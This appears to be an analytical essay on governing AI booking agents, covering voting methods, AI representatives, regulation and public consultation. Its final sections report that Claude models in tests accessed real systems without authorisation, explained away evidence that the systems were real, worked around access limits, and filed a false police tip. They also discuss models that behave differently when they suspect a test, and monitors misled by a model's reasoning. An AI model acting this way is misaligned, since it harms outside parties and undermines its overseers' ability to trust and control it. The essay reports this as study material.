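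**Bridging** methods favor proposals supported by groups that usually disagree. One version multiplies the groups' approval rates, and another takes the lower of the two. If 70% of each group wanted booking agents to identify themselves as AI, that principle would score 0.7 on the second measure, while every principle on the town's separate lists would score zero. A bridging rule is therefore good at finding agreement, but it doesn't help settle disagreements and may leave out the one that made a vote necessary.

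A statement vague enough to offend nobody, such as "be fair to patients", may not win more support. In two sets of votes, *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) found that highly ambiguous statements didn't win over people who had opposed the idea, and they made its supporters less enthusiastic.

The more serious weakness is that someone has to identify the opposing groups. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) studied Community Notes, which lets users of the social network X add corrections to posts. The system publishes notes that people with different views rate as helpful, but its model places everyone on a single scale from left to right. The study found another, largely separate division, which it tentatively interprets as trust in institutions. Published notes may therefore have support from both sides of the first division but not the second. Small language communities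 also lost notes because too few people from the other side were available to rate them. If the town divided its residents by age, it could miss a deeper split between people who have an agent and people who phone.

For the booking agent, a sensible order would be to adopt bridging proposals first, then let minorities block the remaining proposals that would harm them most, and decide the rest by majority vote. The process would also need a fixed way to break voting cycles, agreed before anyone knows which rule it would favour.

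### From counting to discussion

All these methods take people's preferences as they are. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a different tradition, deliberative democracy, in which a decision's legitimacy depends on the reasoning that led to it as well as the vote count. Discussion can also add options. If the shift workers explained why they ranked two-hour holds last, somebody might suggest pausing the two hours while a patient is at work, a new option that might beat all three on the ballot.

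Deliberative polls show that ordinary people can do this, but they involve only a few hundred people and take a lot of each participant's time. AI could help by mediating between people or by representing them.

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which reads participants' opinions, drafts a group statement and revises it after they criticise it. In a large British study, people preferred its statements to those of human mediators. Flechtner (2026) objects in *The Deliberative Deficit* that this preference doesn't show that participants engaged with one another's reasons, since the machine may simply have found wording that everyone could accept. The objection matters a great deal if the aim is mutual understanding, but acceptable wording might be enough for a town that needs a rule quickly.

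*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) favours AI that finds agreement among positions people have already expressed over AI that writes the agreement itself, because the latter may replace people's discussion. AI can also help before a discussion starts. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people considered an issue with an AI's guidance and then talked to one another. The gap between the most extreme opinions in each group shrank by 0.56 points during the discussion, compared with 0.37 in the control groups, though individuals changed their opinions about as much in both cases.

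### Representatives in simulated discussions

An *AI representative* is an AI agent that argues for one person's views in a group discussion. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of AI representatives so far, first with simulated people and then with real ones. Most of the researchers work at Google DeepMind.

In the simulations, a language model wrote life stories for a varied set of imaginary Americans. A representative interviewed each persona about a topic in AI policy, then joined a discussion with four other representatives. Each representative sent one message per round. After each round, a separate "Policy Writer" agent revised a draft policy.

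The researchers first ran 1,000 open-ended discussions of how to govern swarms of AI agents. The representatives agreed at the earliest opportunity in every discussion, and 916 of the final policies required human approval for some kinds of action. Such quick agreement made it hard to tell whether the representatives were defending anyone's interests. The researchers therefore switched to having them divide a budget among four priorities, a task in which one person's gain was another's loss. For privacy, the priorities were consent, limits on government surveillance, collecting less data, and people's ownership of their data.

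They measured influence by comparing the budget a persona wanted with the one the group adopted:

similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets).

Suppose a person wants to give the four priorities 40, 30, 20 and 10%, and the group gives each of them 25%. The differences are 15, 5, 5 and 15, which add up to 40. Half of that is 20, so the similarity is 80.

A group that split the money equally without listening to anyone would also give this person a score of 80. A fairer measure of influence is how much closer the persona's own group came than other groups that discussed the same topic. For a parallel run of 6,000 deliberations that used only Google's Gemini models, Anthis and colleagues report an average similarity of 75.0 for a persona's own group and 68.8 for other groups, so having a representative raised the average by about six points.

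The main experiment covered 5,947 deliberations and varied the instructions that personas gave their representatives. (Another 53 dropped out because models refused to discuss biological research.) Representatives gained influence when their personas told them to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferences in numbers, and when they spoke later in the round. Telling them to argue more analytically made no difference. Of the five underlying models, Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and Mistral Large the least.

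In the parallel run, every ten extra words in a message's target length brought the group's budget 0.36 points closer to the persona's. Going from the shortest target, 5 words, to the longest, 100, would bring it about 3.4 points closer, which is more than half the benefit of having a representative at all. Going from the most to the least cooperative instruction would bring it about 3.1 points closer. More encouragingly, exaggerating a preference worked no better than stating it accurately, and in the main experiment it worked less well.

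These effects could recreate the problem of the appointment slots. A resident who tells her agent to be long-winded and stubborn gains influence if the others don't, and probably protects herself if they do. If everyone does this, nobody gains an advantage and the discussion becomes longer and less cooperative. Anthis and colleagues suggest limiting how often each agent may speak. Giving each agent the same number of words and randomizing the speaking order would also help, though neither would stop an agent from refusing to compromise. Equal access to good models would be harder to arrange.

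### What people thought of their representatives

Anthis and colleagues then recruited 814 Americans through an online platform, with quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation. They excluded 68 people who failed an attention check, which left 746. In this preregistered study, each participant tried three ways of setting a budget, in random order and on different topics.

| | Speaking directly | AI representative | Single AI |
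|---|---|---|---|
| **What the participant does** | Joins the discussion in person | Gives an interview | Gives an interview |
| **Who discusses the budget** | The participant and four AI agents | Five AI agents | Nobody: one model writes it |
| **Average satisfaction, from 1 to 10** | 7.6 | 6.9 | 6.1 |

Participants liked having a representative more than giving their views to a single AI, and liked speaking for themselves best. They rated the representative and single-AI processes about equally for fairness. Using a questionnaire, Anthis and colleagues found that representatives closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and speaking directly. On the ratings in the table, representatives closed 0.8 points of a 1.5-point gap, or a little over half.

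The label "speaking directly" could mislead, because the participant was the only human in the discussion. The study therefore can't show how AI representatives compare with a citizens' assembly, or even with a conversation between neighbours. When the researchers asked people to compare representatives with a discussion among humans, opinion split evenly, but nobody had tried the human version in the study. Generalising from groups of one person and four agents is also risky, because *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that changing the proportion of AI agents in a group altered the strength and content of the consensus and how far people felt it was theirs. These effects didn't rise steadily with the number of agents.

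Most participants thought their representative had expressed their opinions accurately. Some disagreed, including one who wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled." People whose representatives were told to be less cooperative were more favourable than average towards using one instead of speaking for themselves. A company that sold representatives would therefore have a commercial reason to make them stubborn. Stubbornness also gave representatives more influence in the simulations.

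### Wider participation, manipulation and sameness

The main argument for representatives is that people have little time. A resident might give a ten-minute interview about booking agents but never attend five evening meetings. Anthis and colleagues add that representatives could discuss technical subjects that would take people weeks to learn, or confidential information that companies and governments can't share with the public. In the town, they could examine how urgently each patient needed care without showing anyone's medical records to the neighbours. But residents couldn't check whether their agents had used this information well without seeing it themselves.

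People may not check what their agents say for them, even when they can. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where agents interview their users and then join discussions on their own. The agents write proposed statements and rank them, and the site combines the rankings with the Schulze method, a voting rule designed to cope with majority cycles. Users can correct anything their agent has said. Only 8 of the 91 people with an agent hosted on the site had ever revised one of its opinions, although the site emails them each week about an action that may need review. Some of the other 83 may have been satisfied with their agent's opinions, but others probably never looked.

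There is also evidence that these agents sound alike. Low and colleagues scored how similar the opinions in each discussion were. Opinions that agents wrote by themselves averaged 0.745, while those based on an interview about the specific topic averaged 0.649, though there were only 33 of the latter. In one discussion, 36 of 54 agents began with the same four words. Statements that most agents recognised as their own also tended to be too general for a policymaker to use. The finding that vague statements don't win support was based on people's votes, whereas AI models made the judgements on HABERMOLT. The two results seem to conflict, perhaps because agents accept vague statements more readily than people do.

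Flechtner gives a more systematic comparison, based on 1,320 discussions among groups of five AI agents. The topics came from 12 real citizens' assemblies, whose members had answered the same questions before and after they met.

| | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Quality of discussion, from 0 to 4** | 2.98 | 2.94 |
| **Distance between members' views beforehand** | 18.8 | about 6.5 |
| **Change in that distance afterwards** | −1.2 | +0.3 to +0.4 |

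The agents were as polite as people and gave reasons just as well, but their views started out only about a third as varied and didn't move closer together. Most of the agents had identical instructions, which would make their views similar, so Flechtner ran a small pilot of 60 discussions with agents given different outlooks drawn from assembly members' real answers. Their views then varied more than people's, but their reasoning still didn't improve the way people's usually does. The models in these tests, such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, are about a year old. Newer ones may do better, although Flechtner cites research in which more recent models were no better at this kind of reasoning.

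AI representatives that share the same defaults could make a divided public look united. *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026) asked people and AI models to choose between values, such as honesty and equity, in ten scenarios. Human majorities ranged from 52 to 74%. Where most of the models' choices matched the human majority, 87 to 99% of them did, and in three scenarios the models favoured the opposite value. If representatives fell back on such defaults whenever an interview left something out, a town split 55 to 45 could appear almost unanimous. The count might then miss a minority that a proportional method would have protected.

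The voting method can limit some of the damage. *Generative AI voting* (2026) studied AI assistants that vote for people who would otherwise abstain, and concluded that fair methods of collective choice are resilient to the models' biases and inconsistencies. This finding is reassuring about the overall result, but it doesn't help a resident whose own agent voted for the wrong rule.

Deliberate manipulation is harder to deal with than honest mistakes. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried about it. A company that would benefit from unlimited slot-holding could coach its customers' agents, or supply agents that favour its position without telling their users. Under the standards in Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem*, AI summaries of public input should be faithful to what people said, preserve disagreement, and let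 people trace and contest what a system attributes to them. These standards would suit representatives as well. A resident who could trace each of her agent's arguments back to her interview might notice one that came from elsewhere.

The town could avoid many of these dangers by having representatives gather arguments but not vote. An agent could interview a shift worker after midnight and raise her objection to two-hour holds in a discussion she would miss. The town would then send every resident a short list of rules, with the main arguments for and against each, and ask them to rank the rules themselves. Some residents wouldn't reply, and the town would have to count them as absent instead of letting an agent guess their rankings.

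## What can policymakers decide, and how can the public take part?

Only a body with legal or practical power over agents could enforce whichever rule won the residents' vote. Policymakers can forbid conduct, require approval or disclosure, assign liability, set technical standards, or choose what public bodies buy. Policy scholars classify such powers in several ways, including one cited by Fourie that divides them into "carrots, sticks and sermons", meaning incentives, binding rules and persuasion. For agents, it is more useful to ask what each power can be used to decide.

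### Five tools

A ban applies to every agent, whoever it acts for. The European Union's AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with limited exceptions, according to AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software. A clinic in the EU therefore couldn't normally use an agent to judge its receptionists' moods from their voices. A law against holding more than one appointment slot per patient would also apply to every agent, and it would be easier to enforce than a ban on inferring moods from voices.

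Approval and disclosure rules leave the conduct legal but attach conditions to it. Under the AI Act, companies will have to show that "high-risk" systems meet certain requirements before selling them. Since 2 August 2026, according to AAIF, a disclosure rule has also required providers to design AI systems that deal with people to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious. An agent that deals only with another machine is exempt. A booking agent that phones the clinic must therefore make clear to the receptionist that it is an AI, but one that fills in the clinic's web form need not tell anybody. Most slot-holding would happen through web forms.

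Liability rules determine who pays when something goes wrong. In May 2026, Colorado's legislature passed a law on software that influences important decisions about people. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official summary, says the law sets out how courts should divide fault between developer and deployer when someone sues for discrimination under existing law. The law creates no new right to sue. A patient turned away by a clinic's software because of her race could benefit from this rule, but a patient who waits longer because other people's agents hold appointment slots would still have no claim.

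A technical standard specifies how agents are built or how they identify themselves. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a survey of replies to a US government consultation, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) found that many companies wanted each agent to carry verifiable credentials that show what it may do and can be revoked at machine speed. Credentials could help a clinic see that five appointment holds all come from one patient's agents. Such standards are usually voluntary at first, but Wallsten and Oh Lam expect them to become hard to avoid, because courts may use them to judge reasonable care, and insurers and government buyers may require them.

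A government can influence how agents behave through what it buys, without passing a law for everyone. In July 2025 the US president ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. A public hospital could refuse to buy booking software that lets one patient hold several appointments. But the American order shows that a government can also use its budget to push for its own idea of good behaviour, with less debate than a law would need.

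### The law in December 2026

The AI Act has no special category for agents, but the European Commission considers the Act's existing definitions of models and systems enough to cover them. The Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system because it usually has some kind of interface. An agent's developer may therefore have to follow one set of rules for the model and another for the finished product.

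Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models by evaluating them, restricting their access to the European market, and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models*. The strictest duties concern "systemic risk", which the Act defines broadly enough to include harm to society as a whole. However, the risk must come specifically from the capabilities of the most advanced models. Millions of agents holding appointments would probably not qualify, because a fairly simple program can hold three slots.

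The rules for systems depend on how they are used. A system is high-risk if it needs an outside assessment and is either one of certain regulated products or a safety component of one. It is also high-risk if its use is on a list that includes hiring, credit scoring and emergency patient triage. The rules for listed uses were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives new dates of 2 December 2027 for those uses and 2 August 2028 for products. The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses under certain conditions, so the public could campaign to add the allocation of medical appointments without reopening the whole Act.

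One criticism of this system is that providers of agents must obey several laws at once, including the EU's data protection law and its Cyber Resilience Act (Panai, Feliciano and colleagues, *AI Agents Under EU Law*, 2026). Fourie objects that the AI Act has no way to assess benefits to society alongside risks. If an agent shortened everyone's wait, its developer could not count that benefit when working out which tier the agent belonged to. This is a real gap, though a benefit test might also help companies argue against safeguards by promising large gains.

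Three US states have passed similar laws on the largest developers of advanced models. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes all three.

- **California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, requires published safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers, and gives developers 15 days to report serious incidents.
- **New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.
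- **Illinois's SB 315** also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits, beginning in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

These laws would do nothing about the town's queue. California's, for example, covers catastrophic risks, such as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Slot-holding adds a few days to many people's waits, so no single incident would come near that threshold, even if the total harm across the country were large.

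### Guidance written for agents

Officials have moved faster with voluntary guidance. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's risks in advance (for example, by restricting its tools and access), make people accountable for what it does, add technical controls, and help users act responsibly.

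The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) followed in February. In *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, NIST promises to support industry-led standards, open-source protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. Its stated aims are confident adoption and American dominance of the technology. The work was still under way in October, when Booth (2026) published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, the second post in a NIST series on how agents prove who they are and what they are allowed to do.

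The same month, NIST and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, issued ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test very capable agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses "super intelligence" for what most people call AI. It defines a "control incident" as a significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that compromises the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An agent could cause such an incident by breaking into a clinic's calendar, but not by holding three slots with its user's permission, because its operator allowed that. The practices include coordinating with affected parties, but only after an incident.

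The United Kingdom's regulators for competition, communications, data protection and financial services work together in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which asked companies about agents between October 2025 and April 2026. *Key Takeaways from the DRCF Thematic Innovation Hub first series* (Jones, 2026) sets out the lessons that the forum's chief executive drew. One idea was "intent-expiry", meaning that an agent's authority ends when it has finished its task, such as finding a mortgage. In the town, a patient's agent would lose its permission to hold slots once she confirmed one. This would return some slots sooner, but the agent could still hold three while she decided.

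| Measure | Position in December 2026 | Written for agents? | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| **EU rules on general-purpose models** | Enforceable since August 2026 | No | Systemic risks, including risks to society |
| **EU rules on high-risk systems** | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | No | People's health, safety and rights |
| **California, New York and Illinois laws** | California's in force, the others from January 2027 | No | Severe harm from advanced models |
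| **Colorado's 2026 law** | Duties due from January 2027 | No | People whom software helps to judge |
| **Singapore's framework** | Voluntary | Yes | Safe and accountable use |
| **NIST's work on agents** | Voluntary and unfinished | Yes | Security, identity and compatibility |
| **UK regulators' joint work** | Discussion, with no new rules | Yes | Users, liability and competition |

The guidance written for agents mostly protects users and the organisations that deploy agents. The UK work goes a little further, because companies warned regulators that a few model providers could gain too much power and lock out smaller firms. The EU's rules come closest to covering effects on society, but they were not designed around agents. None of these measures deals directly with the combined effect of many obedient agents on people who share a service with the agents' users.

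### One model, two agents, three kinds of regulation

Suppose a clinic can buy either of two agents built on the same model. When a patient cancels, both use the waiting list to predict who is most likely to turn up. The first recommends a patient to a receptionist, who decides whom to call. The second is allowed to offer the slot and confirm the booking itself.

Under the EU's risk tiers, the two would almost certainly be classified the same way because they have the same purpose. If the clinic used them to rank emergency patients, both would be high-risk. For ordinary specialist appointments, both would probably fall outside the high-risk list, though they might still be high-risk if they counted as medical devices. Having a receptionist in charge would not by itself change the tier. The law firm Arthur Cox explains that the Commission treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk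 systems, not as a reason to exclude them from the category.

Colorado regulates by **sector**. *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) covers software that materially influences decisions about access to education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services. Ranking and recommending both count as influence, so the receptionist's presence makes no difference here either. The law excludes "routine scheduling" unless it materially influences access to the service, so an agent that offers a cancelled slot to the next person in the queue is probably exempt. But both of the clinic's agents favour patients who seem reliable, and might keep moving a patient with a history of missed appointments to the back, which could count as materially influencing access.

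If that materially restricted her access to care, the clinic would have 30 days to tell her in plain language what the decision was and what part the software played in it. She could ask the clinic to correct inaccurate personal data and to have a person reconsider the decision, although the clinic must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". These rights don't help a patient who finds no free slots because other patients' agents have taken them, since nobody has made a decision about her.

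An **agentic profile** would give the two agents different ratings. The agent that recommends needs a person for the critical decision, so it would rate about A.3 for autonomy and E.2 for efficacy. The agent that books by itself would rate about A.4 and E.3. A regulator could require every agent at A.4 or above to keep a log and let staff reverse its actions. But the same rule would cover an agent that sorts holiday photographs unsupervised, unless the regulator also set a minimum for efficacy, which is harder to rate.

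The best trigger would combine sector and permissions. A list like Colorado's would determine whether a decision is important enough to regulate, and the agent's permissions would determine how strict the duties are. Both of the clinic's agents would have to explain their rankings, and the one that books by itself would also have to give a receptionist an hour to reverse each booking. Companies asked the UK regulators for something similar. According to Jones, they opposed labeling systems "agentic" or "not agentic" and wanted duties that depend on a system's autonomy and the risk in its setting.

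### Designing around the thresholds

Any threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it. If stricter duties began at A.4, the seller of the second agent could add an "approve" button, which a busy receptionist would press two hundred times a day without reading the names. The agent would then be classified as A.3, but patients would be treated the same as before.

Colorado's lawmakers anticipated part of this problem. A "meaningful" human review must be done by someone who has the training and authority to change the decision, looks at the relevant evidence, and doesn't default to the software's answer. That standard applies when a patient asks for a review, but a regulator could apply it to routine approvals too. The regulator could also check how often the receptionist disagrees with the agent, which is harder to fake than oversight that only requires a button.

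A company might also try to escape the rules by describing its product as something else. For example, it might sell a general office assistant, show clinics how to rank patients with it, and forbid this use in its terms of service. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, such a disclaimer isn't enough if the company's examples or marketing promote the forbidden use. A system also counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything without consistently excluding high-risk uses. Colorado's exemption for chatbots is similar. It requires a policy against using the chatbot's output in important decisions, but it doesn't apply if anyone markets, configures or intends the chatbot for such decisions.

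A company could also try to avoid a high-risk classification by splitting one agent into several, so that one collects data, another scores patients and a third sends the invitations. This would not work under the draft guidelines, which Arthur Cox reports assess complex and agentic systems as a whole. If a clinic changed an ordinary assistant's purpose in a way that made it high-risk, the clinic could take on the provider's duties. The newsletter p4sc4l adds that authorities can penalise a provider who classified a system as low-risk to get round the Act.

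These safeguards depend on somebody noticing a problem, because providers initially classify their own systems. The guidelines are still a draft and will not be binding even when final. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

Thresholds based on a company's size are harder to dodge, but they can exempt small companies whose agents are widely used. A small firm whose booking agent became popular in every town in New York could still have well under $500 million in revenue, and the RAISE Act would not apply to it.

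The town can regulate the slots themselves without thresholds by limiting each patient to one. This limit applies to every agent, whatever its autonomy, size or purpose, so adding an approval button would not change the number of slots an agent can hold. A patient could still get round the limit by booking under a relative's name or at several clinics. Reliable credentials for agents would make this harder, so NIST's work on identity could help with a societal goal even though its main purpose is security. However, clinics would have to share information about who is seeking treatment, which many patients would want to keep private.

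### Who answers written consultations

Governments most often consult the public by publishing questions and accepting written answers. NIST's AI centre asked about the security of AI agents this way in January 2026. In its notice (Federal Register, 2026), the centre encouraged respondents to draw on their experience of "developing and deploying" agents, which few patients have.

Wallsten and Oh Lam counted more than 80 substantive replies by the March deadline. The roughly 70 respondents they list are mostly technology companies, consultancies and trade associations, including Google, Amazon, OpenAI and JPMorgan Chase. University researchers, a few policy groups and California's privacy regulator also replied. The list includes no patients' group or general consumer organisation. Individuals may have sent shorter comments that did not count as substantive.

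Respondents most often asked NIST to extend its existing frameworks to agents rather than build a new system. Trade associations wanted guidance to be voluntary and flexible. Cybersecurity Dive reported that TechNet, which represents technology companies, asked for a "collaborative, iterative approach" based on practical guidance and testing. NIST published its own account in May. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) found wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that these threats are holding back adoption. Respondents wanted the government to offer guidance, help companies share information and promote standards. NIST has since done more work of this kind, but it had announced much of it before the deadline for responses, so not all of it can be credited to them.

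Wallsten and Oh Lam think industry is unlikely to capture the process for now, because the companies that replied sell different parts of an agent and want different things. They worry more that one company's design could become the standard and shut out its rivals. Their argument is good on competition between companies, but people outside the industry still have reason to worry, because firms that disagree about credentials may all be content to leave waiting times off the agenda.

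A resident's comment to NIST about the queue would also have been off topic, since the consultation was about security. The same is true of a draft vocabulary of attacks on AI systems and agents, which is intended for people who design, deploy, evaluate or govern such systems. NIST (2026) is accepting comments on it until 18 December.

The UK regulators' exercise also dealt with agents and heard mainly from firms. It included a call for input and round tables in London and Edinburgh, and the three participants whom Jones quotes work for Salesforce, Skyscanner and a start-up. Duball reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the Commission opened a consultation on its high-risk guidelines on 19 May. That consultation concerned AI in general, but it may have been the better opportunity for patients, because the guidelines include practical examples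 of systems that are or aren't high-risk. A patients' group could have asked for an example about allocating appointments, a precise request that officials could grant.

### Colorado's deliberation and the law it discussed

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, which supporters called the first comprehensive one in the United States. In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a deliberative poll on the law's proposals with 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado, alongside control groups of 273 and 67. Participants discussed AI in workplaces, health care and housing, as well as consumer rights and the legal duties of developers and deployers.

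The poll asked about software that predicts and decides, such as a program that scores job applicants, not generative AI or agents, so it applies better to the clinic's ranking of patients than to patients' own agents. The Colorado group was also so small that, even if it had been a random sample, a result of 50% could have been off by almost 14 percentage points in either direction, compared with 7 for the national group. The poll could have shown that Coloradans strongly favoured a proposal, but not which side was ahead if they were almost evenly split.

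Seven months later, Colorado had repealed and replaced the law. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to growing concern about overregulation, reflected in the Trump administration's efforts to override state AI laws and the EU's decision to delay its own rules. A working group convened by the governor drafted a new framework. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported in March that the group had agreed unanimously and included the Colorado Technology Association, an industry body. Colorado House Democrats said the new bill would enact many of the group's recommendations.

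Legislators introduced the bill on 1 May 2026 and passed it by 57 to 6 in the House and 34 to 1 in the Senate's final vote. Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May. The new law removed the duty to assess a system's impact in advance but kept the requirements for notices, explanations and human review. The state's attorney general enforces it and, until 2030, must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law's start date of 1 January 2027.

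Rose (2026), a former Meta policy official, cites the repeal in the opinion piece *Toward Representative AI Governance* as a sign that policymakers are struggling to keep up with AI and should turn to the public for guidance. Members of the public had already deliberated on this law, but their deliberation had no fixed place in the process. The working group had seats for organised interests, while no rule required anyone to respond to the participants' conclusions before the legislature voted. A legislature could change this with little effort by having a committee publish its response to a deliberative poll before taking up a bill on the same subject.

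### From a county assembly to the United Nations

Snohomish County, in Washington State, asked residents about its own use of AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes how 40 randomly selected people met over three weekends in 2026 and spent more than 1,000 hours in total. They considered bias, accuracy, transparency, the environmental impact of data centres and how AI could improve county services. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations with strong consensus.

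This assembly dealt with AI in general, and mainly with the county's own use of it. That narrow scope is an advantage, because a county can follow many of the recommendations through its own staff rules and contracts, without waiting for a state law or a developer's agreement. The assembly could have said very little about agents that residents use at home. But a county that runs clinics could ask its next assembly how many appointment slots an agent may hold there, and set that limit in its booking system. Rose lists other public exercises on AI, including the Utah Common Ground Panels and Engaged California. The large deliberation that focused on agents, the Industry-Wide Forum that Stanford CDDRL describes, was organised with companies, not lawmakers.

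Supporters of public deliberation are still trying to get it included in international decisions about AI. Davies's 2024 report, *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence*, set out options for involving people affected by AI in global decisions, including a global citizens' assembly. The Citizens' Track on AI is now campaigning to make community assemblies and global deliberation a regular part of international AI governance. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and groups from India, Uganda and several other countries.

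The campaign launched a white paper around the time of the UN's talks on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026, and later that month published recommendations for the next round. The campaign is about AI in general, and so far it has produced proposals but has not gained a seat at the talks. In September it began designing a toolkit that communities could use to run their own assemblies on AI. The town could use such a toolkit to discuss booking agents, and its clinics could adopt the result without waiting for a UN agreement.

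## Who checks that agents keep to the rules, and who can change them?

A clinic can enforce a one-slot limit through its own booking system, but it can't check some other rules that way. Suppose the town also decides that agents must not book under a relative's name and must ask their users before giving up an appointment. The clinic's calendar wouldn't show a breach of either rule.

An agent may break such a rule even if its developer meant it to follow the rule. Training makes a behaviour more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and in OpenAI's own tests, its models' compliance with the Model Spec was below 90%. Tests can also miss important situations. A developer that tests its agent only on a calendar with free appointments won't learn what the agent does when there are none. A deployer can also connect the agent to a payment system after testing has finished, so the tests won't have covered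 how the agent uses it.

### Agents that acted on real systems during tests

Several incidents in 2026 showed that agents can act in ways their testers did not intend. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic added a fourth incident in September. Each time, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left it connected.

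Anthropic first thought these incidents were closer to operational failures, because Claude's written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated. After closer study, it decided this reasoning was biased. The models had explained away evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly. Researchers replayed the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more risk of harm but generally carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to evade oversight or had goals beyond the task. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

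Some milder cases are closer to what a booking agent might do. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website, getting round a token or fee that restricted access to data, and using link-shortening services to avoid limits on its own web tool. In other cases, it used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company calls most of this behaviour "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. A booking agent meets the same kind of obstacle when a clinic refuses it a second slot.

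On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website saying that it might have information about an unsolved murder. It was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The police knew nothing about this until Anthropic notified them 81 days later, on 7 October, the date given in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. Those 81 days include the time Anthropic took to notice. The tip did little damage because it was marked as spam in the website's records and nobody had forwarded it to the police. The record was there the whole time, but the police had no way to tell that an AI had written it.

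Outside testers can cause incidents too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a cybersecurity exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model's actions went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and began to monitor runs as they happened. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October.

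### When a model suspects a test

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's pre-release tests, several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems appear to be weakening. In addition, a model that suspects it is in a staged test may behave well for that reason, much as drivers slow down near a speed camera, so an outside body that sees good behaviour learns less about ordinary use. The model may still behave just as well in ordinary use, because it might suspect a test there too.

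A model that suspects it is being tested can also behave worse than it would in ordinary use. In the incidents Anthropic studied, Claude Mythos 5 treated the idea that everything was simulated as a reason to go ahead. Anthropic is therefore cautious about its follow-up tests, in which newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

Outside checkers could rely less on staged tests and more on records of what agents have done in use. Developers already monitor agents in use, often by having one AI model review another's actions and reasoning. But some of Anthropic's newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that no real systems were involved. Other safeguards, including filters shipped with the company's released models, would have blocked it. A monitor that counts the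 slots an agent holds would be harder to mislead than one that reads the agent's reasons for holding them.

### Who can use each kind of check

| Check | Who can use it | What it could show about a booking agent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer's tests** | The developer | Whether the agent keeps to a rule in the situations tested | Nobody tests a situation they haven't thought of |
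| **Independent audit** | An auditor with access | Whether the developer's account is correct | The developer often decides on the access |
| **Incident report** | Whoever notices the incident | What went wrong and whom it affected | Holding three slots looks like normal use |
| **Identifier or register** | Clinics and regulators | Which bookings come from the same patient's agents | It works only if many agents and clinics use it |
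| **Complaint** | Anyone affected | Harm that nobody was looking for | A patient can't see why she is waiting |

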